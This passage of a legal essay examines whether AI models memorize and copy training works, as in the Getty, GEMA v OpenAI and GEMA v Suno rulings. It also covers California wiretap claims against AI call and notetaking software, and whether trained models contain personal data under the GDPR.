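In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the judge held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. She drew on *Sony v Ball* (2004), where another judge had held that a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second in which it held data from a game. On the agreed facts, Stable Diffusion had never contained a copy.

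The literal words of the Act favored Getty, since they define an infringing copy by how someone made it, not by what it contains. But on Getty's reading, if a historian illegally photocopied journal articles while writing a book, the book might be an infringing copy of the articles even if it quoted none of them. The judge's reading avoids this, but, as Getty complained, it lets a company train a model in a country with laxer law and then sell it in the UK.

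Stability had also offered analogies for what a model does. The judge found them "invariably controversial" and decided the case without any.

Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the case as under appeal, so anyone relying on the judgment should check whether the Court of Appeal has since ruled.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the nine lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each one with simple questions in German, such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and gave the court screenshots of the answers. Some of the answers came from a customized version of the chatbot the lawyers had set up as an expert on lyrics, with web search switched off.

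OpenAI and the court disagreed about whether memorization describes a model's outputs or the model itself. OpenAI said the term meant only that a model can generate text identical to its training data in response to certain prompts. The court, citing research papers that GEMA had filed, took it to mean that the trained model's parameters contain the training text completely, not just information drawn from it.

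The judges compared the lyrics with the models' answers and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics. They reasoned that texts so long and complex do not match by chance. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, and showed how a user can do that with a riddle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. One task was to give another word for "without breath", and another was to calculate 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's short questions had not led the models to the lyrics in this way.

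This approach explains why the court could decide without an expert. German judges evaluate the evidence freely, and anyone can compare two sets of lyrics. The court also considered it irrelevant how exactly memorization works, or whether one calls it "storing", "copying" or, as OpenAI preferred, reflecting what the model had learned. An expert's explanation of the mechanism would therefore not have changed the result.

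OpenAI objected that, unlike with every earlier technology, nobody could identify a set of data in the model that embodied a lyric. The court replied that copyright law does not require this. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy of the song, and to a progressive JPEG, an image file with information about the picture scattered throughout. The analogies work well against the objection that the lyric is in no single place. They fit less well because an MP3 plays the same way every time, while a chatbot's answers vary and are sometimes partly invented.

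The weakest part of the court's findings in GEMA v OpenAI is that the model's parameters contained the lyrics completely, because several answers got only part of a song right. For "Männer", only the first four lines, or 15 words, matched. GEMA blamed the errors on the randomness that ChatGPT adds when it picks tokens, but OpenAI denied that its models had a separate step of this kind. An expert with access to the token probabilities could have tested GEMA's explanation.

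Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens to show that a model has memorized a text, far more than the 15 words in this case. The difference did not change the outcome, because the directive also protects parts of works and the court found those 15 words original enough. In another case, a match this short may not prove memorization.

The court treated preparing the data, training the model and using it as separate steps. The data mining exception covers copies that a company makes to prepare the data for analysis. It does not cover a lyric that stays in the model's parameters, because that copy serves no further analysis. OpenAI had also said that its models were not designed to reproduce training data, which made it hard to argue that it had made these copies for data mining.

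The court added that if companies cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This goes further than the rest of its reasoning, because a company would lose the exception even for works its model had not memorized.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and users only had to ask a simple question. A user who provokes an output, as in the riddle, might be responsible instead. American law may favor AI companies more on this point. In *Cartoon Network*, the court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the lasting recordings, even though Cablevision owned the servers and supplied the programs.

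GEMA had asked the court to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The judges declined because they had no doubts about the meaning of "reproduction" or the limits of the exception. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges pointed to the *Like Company* case, which was already pending before the Court of Justice.

### *GEMA v Suno*

In July 2026, the Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The same chamber had decided the OpenAI case, so the Suno ruling is not independent support for the earlier one.

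Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the case concerned six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that Suno did not dispute training on them. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* adds that Suno had used stream-ripping, or saving music from a streaming service as a file.

Recognizing a tune in a generated song is harder than comparing two lyrics, because the key, tempo and instruments may all differ. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges did the musicological analysis themselves. An expert would have contributed more here than in the OpenAI case, because many pop songs share chord sequences and rhythms, and a musicologist can say which features of a tune are rare enough that a match suggests memorization.

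Munich Regional Court I (2026) again held that memorization in the model is reproduction and that the data mining exception does not cover it, according to Morrison Foerster. It ordered Suno to stop storing the works in the model, whether as parameters or other data structures, and to stop offering that model in Germany. The order also covers altered versions of the works.

The court's ruling on training was new. Under EU conflict-of-laws rules, a court applies the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. GEMA sought protection in the United States against the copying Suno had done there during training, so the German judges had to apply American law, including fair use. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the judges found the training was not fair use.

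Accounts of that ruling differ on its scope. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the court as agreeing that any exploitation of GEMA's repertoire requires a license. According to PPC Land, the court held that training a music generator is not fair use if the generator then reproduces songs from its training data. PPC Land's narrower version is easier to reconcile with *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because the authors in those cases had not shown that users could get substantial parts of their books from the models. American courts do not have to follow a German trial court's view of American law, and it is uncertain whether they would help enforce the part of the order that forbids copying in the United States.

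Getty Images' claim about training failed because no copying took place in the UK, but GEMA avoided that problem by relying on foreign law. An English court can also apply foreign copyright law to a defendant within its jurisdiction, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011). Getty Images has instead pursued its claims about American training in the United States.

### Exchanging the facts

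The London and Munich courts reached different results at least partly because the facts before them differed. If GEMA had accepted, as Getty did, that the model contained none of its works, its claim about the model would have failed in Munich too, because the court there relied on memorization. The copies that OpenAI made while preparing its training data were not part of the Munich case.

Getty would have had a strong case if it had proved that Stable Diffusion reproduces a particular photograph when a user types in its caption. The English test is whether the model has ever contained a copy, and the Act covers reproduction "in any material form". The judge had held that an article can be intangible, citing an EU ruling on cloud storage that the Munich court also cites for its broad reading of "reproduction". Getty would still have had to prove that Stability knew, or had reason to believe,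 that the model was an infringing copy.

Most of the conflict therefore comes from differences in what the claimants argued and proved. The remaining legal question is whether a model "stores" a picture that it can reproduce but that nobody can locate in its weights. The English experts agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of images, which leaves open whether they store some images indirectly. The Munich court decided that the difference between direct and indirect storage does not matter, while no English court has had to decide the point.

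The early American rulings also depended on what the claimants alleged. In 2023, Judge Chhabria dismissed as "nonsensical" a claim in *Kadrey* that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. In 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their pictures. The artists had cited research on memorization and Emad Mostaque's remark about squeezing images into a small file. Under the Copyright Office's 2025 report, whether a model is a copy or adaptation of a work similarly depends on whether it has retained substantial protected expression from that work.

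### Whether a memorized work is in the model

A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025) that a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. They count a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. If the prompt does not supply the words and chance can't explain them, the words must come from the model, whatever form they take there. A model that contains only patterns can still be a copy, because a pattern can be detailed enough to reproduce a particular work. The Munich court cites their article.

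The law professor Edward Lee and the legal scholar Jakub Wyczik have argued against treating trained models as copies. OpenAI similarly argued to the Munich court that every parameter reflects the whole dataset, so no group of parameters corresponds to a particular lyric. It added that the probability of a sequence of words arises only when someone enters a prompt. On this view, a copy first exists when the lyric appears in an answer.

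The argument about prompts is weak, because a record is a copy of a song even though it makes no sound until someone plays it. The argument about shared parameters is stronger. An MP3 player applies the same fixed rule to every file, while a model needs a suitable prompt, which may supply part of the text.

It is possible to measure how much of a passage the model leaves for someone else to supply. In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information. For a passage of 50 tokens at 0.99 each, the total is

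50 × log2(1/0.99) = 0.7 bits

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, specifying the passage takes 7.6 bits beyond what the prompt and the model supply. For ordinary text that the model has not seen, the total is often more than 100 bits. A low total means that the prompt and the model together nearly determine the passage. If the prompt is only a song title, nearly all of the information must come from the model, whereas in OpenAI's riddle the prompt supplied almost all of it. Whether a text is in a model is therefore a matter of degree, and neither side's argument shows how much is enough.

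Some resistance to calling a model a copy comes from concern about the consequences. OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody can make a trained model forget a particular text, and that it might have to withdraw from Germany. The court answered that OpenAI could buy a license, and noted that it had known of GEMA's complaint for a year and, by its own account, needed only six months to train a new model. The court's reasoning is harder to apply when thousands of copyright owners complain at different times. But an anthology with one unlicensed poem infringes the copyright in that poem, however many other poems it contains, and it is hard to see why a model should be different.

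Courts still have to decide how easy it must be to extract a work from a model for the model to count as a copy. The Munich court treated extraction with simple prompts as evidence of memorization but did not require it. It added that a model can be a copy even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Taken literally, this covers memorized passages that no user will ever see.

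The American definition gives courts more reason to set a limit, because the embodiment must be stable enough "to permit" people to perceive the work. *Cartoon Network* shows that courts enforce the limits in that definition. A passage that appears on most attempts is probably a copy, while one that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear probably is not. The passage with a half-percent chance is a harder case. A single user would rarely see it, but a service that received the same opening a million times would produce it about 5,000 times.

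## Reading and learning in wiretap law

Trying to learn what a message says can be a crime under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's wiretap law. American copyright law, by contrast, has no rule about learning. Legislators passed the California act in 1967 to stop people from tapping telephone lines and secretly listening to calls. Plaintiffs now use it against companies whose software transcribes customer-service calls, takes restaurant orders or writes meeting notes.

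### Section 631, clause by clause

Section 631 of the California Penal Code puts four offenses into one very long sentence. It applies to anyone who:

1. intentionally taps a telegraph or telephone line, or connects to it without authority
2. willfully "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message, without every party's consent or in some other unauthorized way, while it is "in transit" or is being sent from or received in California
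3. uses information obtained in this way, or attempts to use it
4. aids, employs or conspires with someone else to do any of these things

A first offender faces a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment, or both. Victims can also sue under a neighboring section for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater. If a court counted each call as one violation, a company that unlawfully analyzed 10,000 calls could owe $50 million, even if no caller had lost any money. The business that hired the software company can also be liable under the fourth clause.

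In the second clause, "to learn" depends on "attempts". The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so a company can be liable even if its software produced a garbled transcript.

"Learn" here has its everyday sense of finding out, as argued in an earlier section. Section 637.1, which dates from the same year, supports this because it punishes people who open someone else's telegraphic message "with the purpose of learning the contents". The wording about reading also suits telegrams. *Penal Code Section 631* (2025), a legislative history, traces the provision back to a California telegraph act of 1862.

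### What the software has to do

Section 631 applies to a "person", which includes a company, and a company can use software to find out what people are saying. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had asked someone to listen in on her telephone call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court objected to an "unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". The listener in *Ribas* was human, so the court didn't have to decide anything about devices. Still, it would be odd if a company could avoid the law by using machines for all its eavesdropping.

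It is less clear whether turning speech into text counts as reading or learning. In *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer required "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of the message. Software from a company called ActiveProspect had recorded what visitors typed into Prudential's online form for life insurance quotes. It stored keystrokes and clicks, rebuilt them into a replay of the visit, and converted some entries, such as email addresses, into codes. Breyer held that this was not reading, because the software followed fixed criteria and did not interpret what people had typed. He contrasted it with Facebook's use of browsing histories to build profiles for advertisers.

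Under this test, a program that only stores sound does not learn what a caller says, while one that summarizes the call or detects anger probably does. Transcription falls in between, but the caller has a better argument than the vendor, who would say that the software mechanically replaces sounds with letters. Speech recognition relies on context to choose between words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too", and the statute covers a message's "contents or meaning", not only its meaning. A stenographer who takes down a call word for word has learned its contents, even without following the subject.

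Training usually happens later, on stored recordings. Breyer held that analyzing a message after it has arrived is not reading it in transit, so this training does not violate the second clause. It can violate the third clause, which covers using the information, only if the vendor obtained that information unlawfully. Training also matters in deciding whether the vendor is an outsider to the conversation.

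### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

Courts do not apply the second clause to people who take part in the conversation. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and played it to others. A California appeals court held that he had not broken this law, since nobody can secretly listen to their own conversation. Judges therefore ask whether a software vendor is more like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the listener in *Ribas*.

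*Graham v. Noom* (2021) concerned FullStory's software, which let Noom replay what visitors did on its website. The judge considered FullStory an extension of Noom, like a tape recorder, because it stored the data for Noom to analyze, and nobody alleged that FullStory used the data itself.

In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another federal judge in California asked whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own purposes. The judge reasoned that the third clause already prohibits use, so requiring use under the second would make the third largely redundant. The judge added that the *Ribas* court had not asked what the listener planned to do with the information.

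Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley*, adopted the capability test in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). Google's contact-center software can talk to callers itself or assist a human agent. In a motion reported in MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*, Google called the software "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". According to ClassAction.org's *Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*, Lin had dismissed the case in 2024 because the statute exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google was helping Verizon serve its customers. She let the case proceed after the plaintiffs amended their complaint. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns software providers that the ability to use the calls may be enough by itself for a claim to survive at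 this stage.

Google also could not use the statute's old words for telephone equipment to get the claims dismissed. According to MLex's *Google fails to dismiss amended claims in US wiretap case* (2025), Lin reasoned that protecting only landline calls would defeat the law's purpose now that smartphones are so common.

*Javier*'s argument from the third clause is good, but the capability test excludes very few vendors. In *Torres*, a few ActiveProspect employees could open customers' accounts to fix problems. Breyer held that this might make the company a third party, even though its contract barred it from using the data for itself. So an AI vendor's promise not to train on calls may not protect it. The vendor would need to show that it can't access the recordings, for instance because only the customer holds the encryption key.

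The requirement to read or learn then becomes the main limit on liability. The *Torres* plaintiffs met the capability test but lost because ActiveProspect had not tried to understand their entries in transit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reached a similar result in *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a case about website chats, though that ruling is not binding precedent. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the plaintiff's evidence showed at most that the vendor *could* read the messages.

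### Voice agents and notetakers

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in California to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card number. The voice was software from ConverseNow, a company Domino's had hired to take orders. Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss Taylor's claims.

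Illston adopted the capability test and found that ConverseNow was plausibly a third party. She wrote that its software "learns from each interaction", and its privacy policy described using calls to improve its products. She later found it plausible that ConverseNow had intentionally "learned the contents" of Taylor's order. Here "learned" has its everyday meaning, whereas "learns" in the earlier passage is the engineers' term. Illston does not confuse the two, but a careless reader might take evidence of training as proof that the software learned what Taylor said.

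ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because Taylor was talking to its software. Illston replied that Taylor had called Domino's and believed she was talking to Domino's. This part of the ruling is the hardest to reconcile with *Rogers*, since no one else was on the line for ConverseNow to eavesdrop on. Taylor's best answer is that her conversation was with Domino's, which used an outside company to conduct its side. Even so, software that answers the phone looks less like an eavesdropper than software that silently listens to two people.

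Another ruling, in August 2026, concerned Otter.ai, whose notetaker records and transcribes online meetings. Otter argued that its notetaker merely serves the person who switches it on. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because it allegedly kept conversations and used them to develop its models. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Judge Eumi Lee let the California and federal wiretap claims proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims.

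Two suits filed in July 2026 concern AI tools that capture speech in different ways. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller heard that the call "will be recorded" but not that another company would receive it and allegedly use it to improve its own AI. The notetaker in *Chamberlain v. Granola* captures sound from a user's own microphone and speakers instead of joining the meeting as a visible participant. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, quote Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

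That line will help the plaintiff show that she did not consent. But Granola can argue that words coming out of a computer's speakers have already arrived, so they are no longer in transit. She could reply that the second clause also covers a message "being sent from, or received at" a place in California. Judges tend to shorten the clause to "in transit", which leaves out the words most useful to her.

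Plaintiffs in federal court also need a concrete injury. Bleicher and Landis report that in July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about the Gemini features in Gmail and Google's other services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

In these AI rulings, the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a violation, so none of the rulings decides that a company broke the law.

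### *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* and lenity

Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, had actual evidence to consider in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025). Jane Doe, who had anorexia, visited a treatment company's website in June 2022 and began seeing its advertisements on Facebook that day. The website used the Meta Pixel, code that sent Meta data on which pages she opened and how long she spent on them. The company had promised visitors never to share their personal information. Doe argued that it had helped Meta violate the second clause of the wiretap law.

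Chhabria held that the page addresses were the "contents" of a communication because they revealed that the plaintiff had looked into treatment for anorexia. The claim still failed on the "in transit" requirement. Each action reached the website about 0.2 seconds before the software sent Meta the data, and Meta then had to reassemble the data before it could use it. Meta also filtered out some information it did not want to keep, but Chhabria compared that to sorting mail rather than reading it.

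He acknowledged that this was a strange result, since Meta does effectively the same thing whether it gets the data just before or just after the website does. But he thought "in transit" could only mean on the way from the sender to the intended recipient.

Chhabria had more difficulty with "attempts to learn." The phrase could be read as covering a company that intercepts a message so that it can study it later. He had raised this reading himself at the hearing and found it plausible, but he rejected it for two reasons. One was that section 632 separately forbids recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. He thought section 632 would be superfluous, at least for this kind of internet communication, if intercepting and storing a message already violated section 631. This is not a strong argument, because section 632 would still cover a participant who secretly records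 a conversation, whom *Rogers* exempts from section 631.

His more important reason was lenity, the rule that courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule gives people fair notice and leaves defining crimes to the legislature rather than the courts. Doe's suit was civil, but the same words define the crime, and they must have the same meaning in prosecutions and suits for damages. California courts therefore apply lenity in civil cases too, and they read punitive civil penalties narrowly.

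Lenity only applies after a court has tried to resolve the doubt in other ways, and the plaintiffs' best argument at that stage is the statute's purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) says that in 1967 the legislature worried about "the development of new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping. A court may conclude from this that the law was meant to stop software that interprets a live call, in which case no real doubt remains. Lenity should matter more to the dispute over vendors, because section 631 does not mention capability and a company would find it hard to know that it may be committing a crime because of something it *could* do with a recording.

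Perkins Coie wrote in *Court Grants Summary Judgment for CIPA Defendant* that it remained to be seen whether other courts would follow Chhabria. One month after his ruling, a federal judge in San Diego adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyzes calls for key phrases and signs of emotion. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) report in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that the judge refused to dismiss the claim.

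Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again, but it has changed very little. As introduced in 2025, SB 690 would have exempted technology used for "a commercial business purpose" from section 631 and several other sections, according to Troutman's *SB 690 Amended* (2026). The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, leaves section 631 unchanged. It ends private suits against websites and apps under the Act's rules on pen registers (devices that record whom people communicate with but not what they say), according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). In his signing letter, Newsom asked legislators to revisit other parts of the Act. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (2026), Pan, Kiefer and Landis take him to mean the wiretapping provision. Plaintiffs may now cite the abandoned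 exemption as evidence that section 631 covers ordinary businesses, but this evidence is weak because legislators drop proposals for many reasons.

### The federal Wiretap Act

The federal Act, which dates from 1968, uses different words:

| | Section 631 | Federal Wiretap Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | reading a message, or attempting to read or learn it | "intercepting" it, which means acquiring its contents with a device |
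| Contents | no definition, so the Ninth Circuit uses the federal one | information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" |
| Timing | in transit, or being sent or received | during transmission, according to the Ninth Circuit |
| Consent needed | all parties | one party, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or tort |
| Exemption | telephone companies and utilities | equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business is not a "device" |

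A company can acquire the contents of a call without understanding them, so recording a call by machine can count as intercepting it. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether transcription is learning.

The federal claim is also harder to win because the business that hires the vendor is a party to the call and normally consents to the software. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit Based on In Transit Requirement* (2025) notes that one party's consent is a complete defense. The Granola complaint tries to avoid this defense by arguing that the company intercepted meetings to violate California law. But the exception to the defense requires a crime or tort independent of the interception, and a violation of section 631 consists largely of the interception itself.

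In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), a judge in Illinois dismissed a federal claim because of the word "device". RingCentral's telephone service had transcribed and analyzed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas report that the judge considered the transcription and analysis essential to RingCentral's service as an "AI-powered business communications platform", and therefore within the ordinary course of business. That reasoning gives providers an incentive to describe AI analysis as their core business. The judge distinguished cases in which a provider used communications for targeted advertising, and a plaintiff could argue that using them to train a vendor's models is similar.

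### One call, argued both ways

Suppose a woman calls an airline to change a flight and mentions that she is traveling for cancer treatment. An automated message has told her that the call may be recorded. A vendor's software transcribes her words as she speaks, labels her as distressed and suggests a reply for the airline's employee to give. A month later, the vendor uses the recording to train its speech model. She sues the vendor in California under section 631.

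The caller's lawyer would start with the suggested reply, because the software could not have produced it without working out what she wanted, and it did so while she was still on the phone. The vendor uses calls to improve its own product, so it is a third party under the capability test and probably under *Graham* too. She agreed to be recorded, but she did not agree to live analysis by a company she had never heard of. If the analysis was unlawful, training on the call was a further violation under the third clause.

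The vendor's lawyer would compare the software to a supervisor who listens on a headset and helps the employee. The airline chose the software, and its employee used the suggestions. The lawyer would also borrow the timing argument from *Doe*. The software can't interpret a sentence before receiving it, and by then the employee has heard it too, so the sentence is no longer in transit. The training took place a month after that. Finally, the lawyer would argue that the rule of lenity resolves any doubt in the vendor's favor.

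The caller would probably survive a motion to dismiss, given *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and *Valencia*. Later, the case could depend on whether "communication" means each sentence or the whole call. If it means the whole call, the software was analyzing the communication while it was still in progress. The whole call is the more natural reading for a telephone conversation, and it fits the words "being sent from, or received at". *Doe* does not rule out this reading, because opening a web page sends a single short message, while a call continues until someone hangs up.

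The vendor would have a much stronger defense if it transcribed calls overnight and could not open the recordings for its own use. The caller might then rely on section 632. The court would ask whether she could reasonably expect that nobody was recording the call, which would be difficult to show because of the warning at the start.

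## Whether a trained model contains personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects personal data for as long as anyone keeps them, whereas California's wiretap law mainly protects messages in transit. Under the GDPR, storage counts as "processing", and all processing needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. If a trained model contains personal data, a company needs a legal basis just to keep the model on its server.

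Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The wording comes from a 1995 directive, written long before people could ask language models for information about other people.

### A birth date in the parameters

Suppose a company trains a language model on web pages. Whenever someone asks when Mia Müller (an invented person) was born, the model correctly answers 14 March 1985. A random guess from the dates in a 70-year span would have about a 1 in 25,550 chance of being right. The prompt contains only her name, so the date almost certainly comes from the model's parameters.

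The date is clearly "information". Even false statements about people count, so a wrong date would too. It also needs little space. Picking one date out of 25,550 takes

log2(25,550) = 14.6 bits

At the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter mentioned earlier, that is about four parameters' worth, plus whatever ties the date to her name.

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam answers, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The sentence the model prints plainly relates to Müller, and the dispute is over whether the model's parameters do too.

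A "natural person" is a living human being, so Mozart's birth date is not personal data. Müller also has to be identifiable for information about her to count as personal data. Many German women share her name, and a user may have to add her town or employer before the answer identifies one of them.

Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the Court excluded means that are illegal or take disproportionate time, cost and labor. Typing a question into a chatbot takes a few seconds, so it would probably not be excluded for the effort involved.

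### The Hamburg paper

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that language models store no personal data. Its main argument concerns the words "relating to". Software cuts the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and converts them to numbers before the model processes them. Training then records how the tokens relate to each other. For example, "ller" probably follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The authority regards this as a fact about the German language rather than about a woman called Müller.

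The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper "Large Language Models and Personal Data" contrasts tokens with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that person owns. The authority thinks that tokens and the relationships between them do not, so it considers the means anyone has of extracting information from a model irrelevant.

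The argument that a model contains no personal data because none of its individual parts is about a person would also apply to a digital address book. No single 1 or 0 in the address book is about anyone, but their arrangement is. The example of "Mü" and "ller" also favors the argument, because "ller" often follows "Mü" in German generally. A high probability of "14 March 1985" after "Mia Müller was born on" is specific to one person.

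The authority's second argument concerns the means needed to extract personal data from a model. It says that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and that extracting real data takes expertise and access to the training data for comparison, and may breach German criminal law. Researchers had reported an attack that cost only $200. The authority replies that this covered 25 million queries, but not the researchers' skill and time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

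That is a reasonable point about attacks that search for any personal data a model may hold. It doesn't help with Müller, because the user only has to ask the model about her, and can check the answer with her instead of against the training data.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no. The Board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and that encoding information does not stop it from relating to someone.

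Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data, such as one trained further on recordings of a person's voice in order to mimic it. For other models, regulators decide case by case. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into training:

- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model
- that someone obtains them through prompts, deliberately or by accident

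A company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. Regulators can examine which sources it left out, what it filtered from the training data, and how well the model resisted known attacks. They can also ask whether it used differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can reach. Filtering the model's answers makes it less likely that queries will reveal personal data, but it doesn't reduce the likelihood that someone could extract the data from the model itself. If the documentation doesn't support the claim of anonymity, a regulator can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

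The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's, since memorization varies between models and between texts. But the condition that the likelihood be insignificant for every person is strict, and a general chatbot that can give a living politician's date of birth seems to fail it. The case-by-case assessment will therefore probably matter most for narrower models, such as one that reads X-rays.

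A model can contain personal data more easily than it can be a copy under copyright law. A birth date, for example, is only a few tokens long, far short of the usual 50-token test for memorized text, and copyright does not protect it.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains the few personal data that it memorized because they appeared often in training, and that retrieving them requires the right prompt. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. Users of a tool that sorts invoices, for example, may never ask about a person whose data the model memorized. The weakness of this approach is that the model file can be used outside the application, and the Board tells regulators to consider unintended reuse and disclosure.

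Neither the Board's opinion nor the Hamburg paper binds a court. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg paper's account.

### Data that only one holder can identify

The Court of Justice's closest recent ruling concerns coded comments rather than a trained model. After Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for their views on compensation. It sent some of their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could match to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A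 lower EU court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that a comment relates to its author because it expresses the author's opinion, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on whether the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify them later. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that coded data are not personal data for everyone, since their status can depend on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the case arose under a separate regulation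 for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

The ruling could matter for a model trained on coded hospital records. If the model outputs "patient 4711 has diabetes", the hospital can look up the patient, but a company that licenses the model may have no way to. The same model could then contain personal data for the hospital and not for the company. The ruling changes nothing in Müller's case, because the user already has her name.

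### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write a test of this kind into Article 4, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. White & Case (2026) relates the proposal to *SRB* and to the broader reading of personal data that followed *Breyer*.

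The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, also opposed it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported giving the Commission power to set detailed criteria. It criticizes the Council for deleting that power and leaving the substance of the new test only in the preamble, which can guide interpretation but cannot override the articles.

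White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. The European Parliament still had to agree on a position before negotiations could begin. For now, Article 4(1) is unchanged, and lawyers have to argue from *SRB*. The amendment would probably not have helped the maker of a general chatbot much, because it can ask its own model about Müller.

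### Erasure, correction and unlawful training

The GDPR gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected and, under certain conditions, to have their data erased. The table shows how the two readings differ.

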